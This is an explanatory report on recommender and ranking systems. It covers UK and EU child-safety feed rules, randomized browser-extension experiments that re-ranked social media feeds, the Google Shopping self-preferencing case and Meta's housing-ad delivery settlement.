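Digital-rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Open Rights Group, object that the Act pushes platforms to suppress lawful speech. This could happen without any intention to censor. In the figures above, the filter hides 198 harmless posts for every 90 harmful ones. These errors are probably most common near the legal boundary, in posts where people discuss recovery, grief or their own bodies. Adults who refuse an age check also get the feed meant for children.

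Ofcom responds through safeguards in its code. The measures restrict what children's feeds recommend, and adults can leave the restricted feed by proving their age or appealing against a wrong age assessment. The restriction on a post ends when a moderator clears it. When an author wins an appeal, Ofcom asks the platform to restore the post's position as far as possible and to try to stop its automated tools from repeating the mistake. Platforms that choose alternative measures must still have particular regard to free expression and privacy.

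These safeguards work best for authors who know their content has been restricted. Someone whose video stops reaching teenagers may notice only a fall in views. The code also lists content appeals as a safeguard for the measure that makes content less prominent, but not for the measure that excludes potential primary priority content, where a mistake harms the author more. I think the reply deals well with errors that someone reviews, but many more errors are never reviewed, and it does little to address those.

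The Integrity Institute, which responded to Ofcom's consultation, argued that age checks will never be fully accurate and can draw resources away from the teams that design systems to limit the spread of harmful content for users of every age.

### The European Union's approach

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their systemic risks every year, rather than giving them an equivalent list of lawful content to keep out of a child's feed. The assessment must cover risks to minors, mental well-being and fundamental rights, and how recommender systems contribute to them. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, such as changes to recommender systems. Freedom of expression is one of the rights in Article 34, so platforms must also consider the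 harm an overcautious filter would do. Article 17 requires platforms to give authors reasons when they remove or demote a post as illegal or contrary to their terms, which helps reveal some errors that would otherwise go unseen.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed. That version cannot learn that a particular child lingers on videos about despair. However, it can still show harmful posts, and it cannot learn what the child dislikes, which the British rule on negative feedback relies on.

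In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on minors under Article 28, which covers all but the smallest platforms. The guidelines advise platforms to prioritise children's explicit choices over behavioural signals such as viewing time, and to reduce the risk that a feed shows children more and more of the same harmful material. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge compliance. In effect, following them means changing the weights in the ranking formula, whereas the British code mostly specifies what platforms must remove from the feed or rank lower.

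The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta in May 2024, both partly about minors. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing its highly personalized recommender system and features such as infinite scroll. That finding is about compulsive use and would apply even if every recommended video were harmless.

### British enforcement and measured effects

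In March 2026 Ofcom wrote to six popular services and asked several of them to make children's feeds safer. Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) records that Meta agreed to extend Instagram's content settings for teenagers to Facebook. TikTok and YouTube said that their feeds were already safe and offered no significant changes.

Ofcom opened its investigation into TikTok on 16 July. TikTok said it was "confident" that it met its obligations, according to CP24's *U.K. opens probe into TikTok’s child safety measures* (2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In November, Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law, told a House of Lords inquiry that "we are only really at the beginning" of enforcement. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026)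 also records the former minister Jeremy Wright saying in the same session that the Act allows for more action than Ofcom is prepared to take.

Surveys have found little improvement so far. In November and December 2025, about four months after the duties began, 73% of children aged 11 to 17 recalled encountering harmful content in the previous four weeks. Ofcom describes this as comparable with the level in March and April. When asked about one such encounter, 35% said it happened while they were scrolling their feed, making personalized feeds the most common route. Ofcom's statutory report, published in October 2026, also found no significant change in the share of children exposed over the first nine months.

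According to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*, the share of users aged 8 to 17 whom services had asked to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%. But an age check improves a child's feed only if the platform also changes what it recommends to users it identifies as children.

The 73% figure is only a rough measure of how well the feed rules work. It includes harm outside feeds, and bullying was its most common component, at 62%. It also counts every child who saw anything harmful, however often. If a child scrolls through 2,000 posts in four weeks and 1% are harmful, as in the example above, the child would see about 20 harmful posts without a filter. A filter that catches 90% would cut this to about 2, but if the remaining posts are spread at random, 86% of children would still see at least one. A large fall in exposure could therefore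 produce only a modest fall in the survey figure.

That does not show such a fall took place. The surveys also lack a comparison group of similar children without the new duties, so researchers cannot use them to separate the law's effect from other changes. Wright suggested that harms may be multiplying while regulators try to keep up. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had warned Ofcom during its consultation that safety technology placed on top of a harmful system might leave that system unchanged. The next section covers experiments that re-rank feeds for randomly chosen users, which can measure the effect of demotion more directly.

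On 15 June 2026, the British government also announced restrictions on under-16s' use of social media (Ofcom, 2026).

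## Experiments that re-ranked social media feeds from outside

If researchers re-rank the feeds of randomly chosen users and leave other users' feeds alone, a later difference between the groups should come from the re-ranking. For a long time, only the platforms could run such tests. Academic teams now run them without a platform's permission by using a browser extension, a small program that changes how web pages appear on a user's computer.

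In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues report the largest of these experiments. They randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to one of five alternative rankings or to a control group. The experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 presidential election. The main outcome was affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other political party compared with one's own. Participants rated their warmth towards each party's voters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and said how comfortable they were having friends from each party.

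### Re-ranking inside the browser

When a participant opened one of the three sites, the extension intercepted the first batch of posts, usually 45 or 50, and sent their text to the researchers' server. A program there, called a ranker, could reorder, remove or add posts before the extension displayed them. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were. The control group's posts also went through the server, which left them unchanged. The researchers set the server to answer after 500 milliseconds in every group so that differences in speed would not distort the comparison.

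The extension therefore worked at the last stage of the ranking pipeline, and a ranker could add posts from outside the batch only by fetching them from other sources.

### What the five rankers did

Two of the rankers only moved posts and comments. Both used Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which also helped to fund these two arms of the study. Uprank Bridging sorted items by the average of six scores, for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. "Bridging" here means helping divided groups to understand each other. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same average but subtracted two others:

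score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The persuasion term covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The toxicity term covers insults, threats, attacks on identity and general toxicity. Suppose a well-argued but angry post scores 0.50 for bridging, 0.60 for persuasion and 0.20 for toxicity, while a mild post scores 0.30 for bridging and zero for the other two. Uprank Bridging ranks the angry post first. With the subtractions, the angry post's score falls to 0.10, so the mild post ranks first.

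Neither formula includes the platform's engagement forecast. The two rankers kept the platform's choice of posts but very little of its order. They moved each item by about 30% of the batch's length on average, compared with about a third for a random shuffle.

The other three rankers brought in new posts:

- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts from several hundred preselected sources. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, had rated these posts as ideologically surprising, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for slavery. The ranker also used posts where the user was likely to agree with the source but not the post, or the reverse. It screened out outrage bait, conspiracy theories and strongly partisan posts.
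- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political or social issues with posts that a smaller OpenAI model had rated at least 3 out of 5 for both the average Republican and the average Democrat. If such posts made up less than 15% of a batch, the ranker added more. The team did not systematically validate these ratings.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 outlets with high reliability ratings, up to 15% of a user's daily posts, and removed nothing. It drew half of the stories from moderate outlets and a quarter each from left-leaning and right-leaning ones, then matched them to topics in the user's feed.

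### Less polarization, worse experience

The bridging rankers started in September 2024 and the others in October. The researchers surveyed participants at sign-up, just before the election, and just before the inauguration in January 2025.

The table gives changes relative to the control group, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least about twice its standard error. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day on the three platforms combined.

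| Ranker | Polarization | User experience | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (0.019) | −0.025 (0.019) | −0.258 (0.150) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (0.017) | −0.016 (0.019) | −0.059 (0.145) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (0.019) | −0.064 (0.017) | +0.064 (0.120) |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (0.018) | −0.010 (0.018) | −0.303 (0.144) |
| Add News | −0.044 (0.017) | −0.068 (0.018) | −0.032 (0.169) |
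| All five pooled | −0.027 (0.012) | −0.038 (0.012) | −0.186 (0.108) |

The pooled fall in polarization was about 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0.003 to 0.05. On the thermometer, the average gap between the two parties was about 40 degrees, and it narrowed by 1.5 degrees (standard error 0.8), just short of significance on its own. About half of that change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with a long-run rise in American polarization of about 0.6 degrees a year, so the effect equals about two and a half years of that rise. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it makes a small and uncertain effect sound large.

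The user experience index combines answers to four questions about whether, in the previous two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen something bad for the world. The index worsened, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers had registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and with that many tests, one may look significant by chance. The decline in user experience would still be statistically significant after a strict correction for ten tests, but the polarization result would not.

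Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Well-being, empathy with the other party and support for political violence did not change significantly. Neither did news knowledge, even with Add News, which was designed to increase it.

Subtracting hostile content seemed to help, though the experiment could not confirm that it did. Only the version of Uprank Bridging that subtracted it had a significant effect, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other.

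### "Without sacrificing engagement"

Daily time fell on two of the three platforms, although the paper's subtitle describes less polarization "without sacrificing engagement". Relative to average use, time fell by about 7% on Facebook (0.37 minutes) and 11% on Reddit (0.20 minutes), and rose by about 11% on X (0.32 minutes). All three changes are statistically significant. They are small in minutes because participants spent only a few minutes a day on these sites on a computer.

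Across the three platforms together, time spent fell by an estimated 2% or so, with a 95% interval from a 5% fall to a rise of less than 1%. The total number of likes, shares and similar actions did not change significantly. The interval is compatible with no loss of time, but also with a loss that a platform would care about. In the Retentive Relevance study, Meta's researchers considered a 0.03% rise in sessions worth reporting.

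Combining the platforms' results also hides which companies gain and which lose. The platforms belong to three different companies, and a gain for X does not compensate Meta for a loss on Facebook. The subtitle describes X best. The result there suggests that X's existing ranking does not maximize the time people spend, so X might adopt a less divisive ranking without reducing that time. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the project's own account of its results, reports that the team does not know why X differed.

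The pooled time figures have another problem. They are supposed to cover all five rankers, but on every platform they match the separate estimates for the two bridging rankers to within 0.001 minutes. The statistical model probably explains this. It compares users on the same date who are the same number of days into treatment, and it generally counts the control group's days from September, when the bridging rankers began. That leaves hardly any control users to compare with users of the rankers that began in October. The separate estimates avoid this problem and vary more. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, the opposite of the pooled result.

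### Drop-out and the limit to desktop computers

More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, and 17,095 installed the extension. Only 9,386 completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey.

Most of this loss does not bias the comparison between groups. Every participant spent at least the first 14 days with an unchanged feed, so people who left in the first week did so before any ranker changed their feeds. Later, the treated and control groups completed surveys at almost the same rate. The loss is a bigger problem for generalizing the results, because people who keep a research extension running for months, for a total payment of $10, may respond differently from those who remove it within days. The smaller final sample also made the estimates less precise. If the true effect on polarization is 0.027, an identical experiment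 would find a significant result only about six times in ten.

The extension could not change feeds on phones, so the researchers accepted only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Someone who split their time equally between the two would have received about half the treatment, which probably weakened the effect on attitudes. The time figures are also harder to interpret, because if a participant got bored with the altered feed and switched to a phone, the extension would record a drop in use even if their total time on the platform stayed the same.

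### Pushing hostile posts down on X

Stray and colleagues built on a shorter experiment that targeted hostile content directly. In that experiment, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked the For You feeds of X users in the summer of 2024. *Science* published their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and hostility to the other side. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of what participants saw before the treatment began.

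*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, reports two experiments that 1,256 people finished. The first, with 727 people, pushed hostile posts down in the feed, and the second, with 529, inserted more of them. Each experiment had its own control group. After three days without changes, the treatment ran for seven days. It cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in the first experiment and raised it by 23% in the second.

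Warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 degrees (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) among people who saw fewer hostile posts, and fell by 2.5 degrees (0.2 to 4.8) among those who saw more. Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects went in opposite directions in two separate experiments, which makes chance a less likely explanation. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, though not in the survey afterwards. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

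Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with these 2.1 and suggest that the line of research may be producing replicable results, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party alone, while the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between feelings towards the two parties. In the larger experiment, the change in feelings towards the other party was not significant by itself.

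The first version of the *Science* paper reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, however, the published version found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they saw.

### Why the 2020 experiments found nothing

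During the 2020 election, Meta and academics ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram users. One replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, another removed reshared posts, and a third showed people less from sources that shared their politics. None measurably changed polarization or other political attitudes. The experiments could test only changes that Meta had approved in advance, as The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* points out.

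The most likely reason for the difference is that the 2020 experiments did not target hostile content. A chronological feed removes the ranking's useful effects along with its harmful ones, and on both platforms it increased the amount of political and untrustworthy content people saw. Whether a post comes from a like-minded source also doesn't determine whether it is hostile. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) reports that Piccardi's team considered such earlier changes rather blunt. Their own ranker moved only the posts they suspected of causing harm.

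The results also depend on the sample. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. Demoting hostile political posts can hardly affect people who rarely see political posts. The effects are also so small that a study can easily miss them. A referee for Brady (2026), *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, warned that a planned experiment with 1,600 people was too small, citing an earlier field study that had found effects of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations with more than 17,000 participants.

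Platforms also change. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker write that what was true of Twitter four years ago may not be relevant to X today, in a commentary that Beckwith quotes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*. No experiment has tested the same ranker on the same platform in different election years, so researchers cannot say how much of the difference comes from timing.

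### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

Hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health in an experiment reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026). For six weeks, their extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if Perspective predicted that at least a third of people would call them toxic. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations (95% interval about 0.05 to 0.25), and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

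One of the control groups had a similar amount of content hidden at random, and its mental health did not change, so missing posts or a disrupted feed probably did not cause the harm. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from others. A user can learn what friends care about even from an unpleasant argument between them. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from personal acquaintances. The harm was close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics.

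The evidence on loneliness is weaker than the main result because the team added that question only after the main follow-up survey in the first of two waves. The sample is also small. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 remained, although drop-out did not differ between the groups.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the larger experiment. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same family of classifiers on the same three platforms, and its estimated effect on well-being was almost exactly zero, with an interval that excludes a decline of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. One study asked about clinical symptoms and the other about good spirits and energy. The larger experiment also demoted toxic posts instead of hiding them, so users could still see them if they scrolled far enough. If that explains the different results, the choice between filtering posts and lowering their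 weight affects users' health as well as what they see. The Warwick estimate could also be too high, and only a larger trial that directly compares hiding with demotion would show which explanation is right.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms label toxic posts and let users decide whether to open them, or moderate friends' posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions. They do not conclude that platforms should leave toxic content alone, since it can also harm people other than the viewer.

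### When a platform adopts the aim for everyone

The browser extension experiments show that people with no access to a ranking model can add an aim to its finished output and shift users' attitudes slightly. A platform could do at least as much, since it also controls the feed on phones and the earlier stages of the pipeline. The experiments do not show that the aim has to be added after ranking, because none of them compared a re-ranked feed with one produced by a model trained on the same labels. A platform could try both.

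The experiments also changed the feeds of scattered individuals, whose friends and favourite authors behaved as before. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform re-ranks everyone's feed. People who become less polarized may share less divisive material, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write posts that the new ranking favours.

Authors could also learn to satisfy the classifier without becoming more constructive. Perspective originally offered a score for nuance, but the team dropped it from both bridging rankers because it mostly measured comment length. Using that score in the experiment would have promoted some long comments, but if a platform had used it for everyone, authors would soon have learned to write longer ones. X's labels for posts that push people to reply address the same problem.

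Some rankers would also become more contentious at full scale. Add News drew on 95 outlets that two rating companies, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, had judged reliable. If a large platform gave those outlets up to 15% of everyone's feed, publishers on the list would gain a huge audience, and excluded publishers would surely contest the list.

Members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let people on Bluesky, a smaller social network, choose feeds of this kind. It will show whether users want such feeds. But people who choose a less divisive feed differ from those who don't, and as long as most of a network keeps its old ranking, people who post have little reason to change what they write.

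## Google Shopping and the promotion of a search engine's own service

Operators can also use added rules to promote their own products. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in its search results. According to the Commission's press release, *Antitrust* (2017), Google did this in 13 European countries, starting in Germany and the United Kingdom in January 2008. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021. Google then lost its appeal to the EU's highest court, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024).

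A comparison shopping service, such as Kelkoo or Foundem, gathers offers for a product from many online sellers, shows their prices and links to the sellers' sites, but sells nothing itself. These services got a large share of their visitors from Google, which also competed with them.

### Two routes to the results page

Google ordered web pages with PageRank, an algorithm that scores a page by the links to it from other pages, and then adjusted the order. PageRank is a formula, not a trained model, but the adjustments worked like the rules added to other ranking systems. The Competition Appeal Tribunal, a British court hearing damages claims by rival services, quotes the decision's account of the adjustments in its *Judgment (Preliminary Issue)* (2025). Google said it made them "to improve the user experience". Some algorithms demoted sites that broke Google's guidelines for webmasters,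 and in a minority of cases employees demoted such sites by hand.

Two Google algorithms, Panda and Algorithm A, tended to push comparison shopping sites down in search results. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Ninth Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2021), these sites were vulnerable largely because they had little original content. This is usually true of sites that compare other companies' offers. The algorithms applied to the great majority of the 361 competing services Google had identified.

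Google's own product results came from a separate database of product data supplied by sellers, and separate algorithms selected them. Google first showed these results on a page called Froogle, which attracted few users. An internal document from 2006 stated that "Froogle simply doesn't work". Google later showed product results on the general results page, in an illustrated box called the Product Universal. In 2013 it replaced this box in Europe with the Shopping Unit, which contains advertisements that sellers pay for when someone clicks on them.

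The Product Universal usually appeared above the general results or level with the first few, and the Shopping Unit always appeared above them, much as X's prompts always appear at the top of its feed. Rival services could appear only as plain blue links. The Commission found that Google's service had many of the features that led Google's algorithms to demote its rivals, but that Google did not apply those algorithms to its own service. Google may not have needed to write an exemption for it, because its product results never passed through the general ranking.

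### What the Commission measured

The Commission analysed about 1.7 billion search queries. Even the highest-ranked rival service appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results. On a computer, the ten results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on general results, and the top result received about 35%. The first result on the second page received about 1%.

People might click on the top result because it is the best one, so the Commission also used evidence of what happens when the same result moves. Moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half. Clicks therefore depend on placement as well as relevance, and a ranking model trained on them without a correction for position would learn to favour whatever was already near the top.

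The table shows the traffic changes that the European Commission announced with the decision. The growth figures cover the period since the conduct began in each country. The falls are sudden drops in traffic to certain rival sites, and the Commission gave examples for only three countries.

| Country | Traffic to Google's service | Sudden falls at certain rivals |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 45 times higher | 85% |
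| Germany | 35 times higher | up to 92% |
| Netherlands | 29 times higher | – |
| France | 19 times higher | 80% |
| Spain | 17 times higher | – |
| Italy | 14 times higher | – |

The growth figures may look more dramatic than they are, because the service started with so little traffic. They probably also include people who clicked an advertisement in the box and went straight to a seller's site. The Competition Appeal Tribunal held that the boxes were part of Google's comparison service as the Commission had defined it.

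The falls in the table are individual cases, but the Commission also found that traffic from Google's general results to almost all competing services had decreased over a significant period in each of the 13 countries. In the five largest markets it examined, rivals' visibility peaked around the end of 2010, dropped suddenly after Google launched Panda, and had not recovered by December 2016. The timing is good evidence that Panda caused the drop, but it doesn't show whether the sites deserved it, because an effective quality rule would also make poor sites less visible.

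### Google's defence

Google argued that its boxes gave people better answers to shopping searches, and that competition law should not punish a company for improving its product. It said that ordinary search algorithms had not always returned the most relevant results for these searches, and that pictures and prices helped users choose. It also said that it held the Product Universal to the same relevance standards as the general results, and that the Shopping Unit appeared in only a small share of searches. The Commission answered that, in most cases, the Shopping Unit still appeared more often than the 361 rivals did among the first four general results.

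Project DISCO's *The Google Shopping Decision* argues there was no evidence that Google deliberately demoted individual competitors. It says Google introduced general ranking criteria that happened to affect comparison services across the board. Project DISCO is a blog of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which supported Google in court.

Google's other main argument was that the Commission was in effect forcing it to share its property. In an earlier case, *Bronner*, the Court of Justice considered whether a newspaper publisher with its own home-delivery network had to carry a competitor's papers. It held that a refusal breaks the law only if, among other conditions, access is indispensable to the competitor and the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from that competitor. Google said the Commission should have had to prove that these conditions were met for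 access to the boxes.

The Commission accepted that Google might improve its search engine by showing some grouped product results, but not by showing only its own. It treated the format of the box as a separate issue from whose results appeared in it. A user who benefits from seeing pictures and prices would presumably benefit from seeing them for a rival's results too.

### Why the courts found the treatment unlawful

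The General Court held that the Commission had to show that Google had departed from "competition on the merits", meaning competition through better products, prices or service. Extending dominance to a neighbouring market was not enough to break the law, even if competitors disappeared as a result. The Commission relied on three features of the market to show that Google had departed from such competition.

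Comparison services needed traffic to improve. More visitors brought more revenue and more data about what people wanted, and persuaded more sellers to supply product details. A service that lost visitors got worse and then lost more. Users looked mainly at the first three to five results and tended to assume that the most visible ones were the most relevant. Rivals could not effectively replace the lost visitors through text advertisements, apps, social networks or other search engines.

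The General Court further reasoned that people value a general search engine because it is open to results from everywhere, so promoting its own results over those of others involves "a certain form of abnormality". An engine that did so would normally risk losing users, so the strategy is rational only if they have no alternative. Google had also once displayed all comparison services in the same way. It therefore had to justify treating them differently.

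Google's claim about quality did not justify the unequal treatment. The judges pointed out that Google never described demoting its rivals while sparing its own service as an improvement in quality. They held that benefits to users could count only as a possible justification, and they found no adequate one. According to an internal email, the Product Universal's placement was meant to "dramatically increase traffic", but the Commission did not need to prove a bad motive, and a good one would not have cleared Google.

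The judges agreed with Google's argument from *Bronner* that the case was partly about access, and thought that the results page resembled an indispensable facility. But Google had actively favoured its own service, which they considered a separate kind of abuse from a refusal to deal. The court did annul the finding of harm to competition in general search.

The Court of Justice did not ban self-preferencing, which means favouring one's own products on one's own platform. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, quotes the Court as saying that the practice is not, as "a general rule", a departure from fair competition. Google's conduct was unlawful because it was discriminatory in the circumstances of this market, and a small search engine could probably have built the same shopping box legally.

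### A quality rule and a priority for one's own product

The Commission found that Google abused its position by demoting rivals while promoting its own service, which Google exempted from the demotion. The Commission did not object to Panda as such. In a passage that the Competition Appeal Tribunal quotes, it wrote that it "is not preventing Google from applying adjustment mechanisms". In each of the 13 countries, Algorithm A was already running before the infringement began, which happened only when Google introduced a shopping box there.

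To illustrate what the exemption can do, suppose someone searches for running shoes and a quality rule halves the score of any site whose content is mostly copied from elsewhere. Both comparison services fit that description.

| Site | Relevance score | No quality rule | Rule for all sites | Google's service exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival comparison service | 0.80 | 1st | 3rd (0.40) | 4th (0.40) |
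| Google's comparison service | 0.70 | 2nd | 4th (0.35) | 1st (0.70) |
| Shoe maker | 0.60 | 3rd | 1st (0.60) | 2nd (0.60) |
| Running magazine | 0.50 | 4th | 2nd (0.50) | 3rd (0.50) |

The rival's score is 0.40 whether or not Google exempts itself, so the rival cannot detect the exemption by studying its own demotion. A user sees Google's service in first place, but the service would also rank first if it had original content and had earned its score. To detect the exemption, an outsider needs to know how Google's service would rank under the rule that applies to everyone else. The Commission addressed this question by comparing the features of Google's service with those of its rivals, but unlike a competitor, it had the power to demand documents and data.

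An operator could apply the same rule to everyone and still come first if it chose a criterion that its own product meets and its rivals do not, such as live prices from a database that only the operator has. An operator may also have a good reason to treat its own product differently. The same box can also serve both aims. The Shopping Unit contained only paid advertisements, but Google said it selected them partly by criteria similar to those for its unpaid product results.

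Google could count visits to its shopping service as easily as any other clicks, so a shortage of data does not explain why it promoted the service separately. Deciding how much weight to give those visits against the user's interest in the best result is a commercial choice that relevance data cannot settle.

The distinction could also determine how much Google owes its rivals. Suppose a service's daily visits from Google fell from 100 to 30 after a demotion, then to 20 when the box appeared. The loss is 80 visits a day if Google would have used neither measure had it acted lawfully, but only 10 if it would lawfully have kept the demotion. The EU courts compared Google's conduct with a world without either measure, but Google argues that this does not bind the British court when it calculates damages. The Competition Appeal Tribunal left that question for trial, and left rivals free to argue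 that the demotions were unlawful by themselves.

### Equal treatment and the Digital Markets Act

The 2017 decision ordered Google to position and display rival services by the same "processes and methods" as its own. Google could comply by opening its shopping boxes to rivals or by removing the boxes. It opened them and left the demotion algorithms unchanged. The claimants in London object that they can participate only by changing their business model, because they cannot place advertisements that lead to their own comparison sites. The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the remedy is adequate.

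Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act, an EU regulation for the largest platforms, forbids a "gatekeeper" to rank its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. Gatekeepers are companies that the European Commission has designated because their platforms are important gateways between businesses and their customers. To enforce the ban, the Commission does not have to prove in each case that rivals lost traffic or could not replace it. The ban also covers prominent display, so a company can breach it without using an algorithm that demotes rivals. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has had to comply since 7 March 2024.

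The Commission opened proceedings on Google Search that same month and reached its decision on 23 July 2026. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (European Commission, 2026) finds that Alphabet favoured its own services in search for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games. Alphabet had maintained that the measures it put in place by March 2024 were sufficient. Its argument about quality seems stronger for services such as translation, where users may well want the result immediately, than for services such as hotel search, where they have more to gain from comparing options.

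*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission fined Alphabet €460 million, or 0.13% of its turnover. The Commission also ordered Alphabet to end the breach and explain how it will comply, with periodic penalties if the breach continues. It published the full decision on 3 September 2026.

Rijo notes that the finding does not cover AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates and places above many search results. If Google starts to answer shopping questions there instead of in a box, the Commission may have to decide whether a summary is a separate service or part of the search engine.

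## Housing advertisements on Meta's platforms

The United States government used a lawsuit to get Meta to add a rule for the benefit of the people who see its ads, whereas Google added rules to its rankings to promote its own service. The government sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and housing ads by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. The two sides settled the same day, and the court approved the agreement within a week.

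The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the lawsuit as the first in which the government challenged algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint alleged that Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by protected traits and offered a tool for finding users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, partly by those traits. It also alleged that Meta's models relied partly on protected traits when selecting which members of an advertiser's audience would see a housing ad.

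Meta dealt with the first two complaints by withdrawing options and tools. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms* page. The third complaint was harder to settle because it concerned the ranking itself, which Meta could not simply withdraw.

### How a neutral advertiser gets a skewed audience

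Whenever Meta has a space to fill, it runs an auction among the ads aimed at that user. The ads compete on their total value, for which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give this formula:

Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's forecast of how likely a given user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. The quality score estimates the overall quality of the ad's text and images. Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bid for each user.

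Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to all adults in a city. The software bids 10 for each person, and the best competing ad has a total value of 0.30 in each auction.

| Viewer | Estimated action rate | Quality score | Total value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 3% | 0.05 | 0.35 | Wins |
| Man | 2% | 0.05 | 0.25 | Loses |

If the model made these two forecasts for every woman and every man, only women would see the ad, even though the forecasts differ by one percentage point. Real forecasts vary within each group, so the skew is usually smaller. But because each auction for an ad space has only one winner, a small difference in predicted clicks can still lead to a large difference in who sees the ad.

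Competition from other advertisers can also skew the audience. If the forecast click rate is 3% for everyone, but competing ads are worth 0.40 in auctions to reach women and 0.20 in auctions to reach men, only men will see the landlord's ad. The landlord didn't ask for either result, and more accurate click forecasts wouldn't prevent them.

The government and Meta described the cause differently. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* repeats the allegation that Meta fed information related to sex and race into its delivery system. Meta (2023) wrote that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an ad even when advertisers cannot target by gender, age or zip code. If Meta is right, removing sex and race from the model's inputs would not be enough. The settlement avoids this dispute by setting limits on the resulting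 audience, whatever the inputs.

### What counts as skew

The settlement required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. An ad's eligible audience is the set of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. The eligible ratio of a group, such as women, is its share of all the ad impressions (single showings of an ad to one person) that this audience received in those 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of the ad being measured.

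The variance of the ad is then

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

where the sum runs over the groups. This differs from the variance in statistics textbooks. If the eligible ratios are 50% men and 50% women, and the ad goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. In other words, a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

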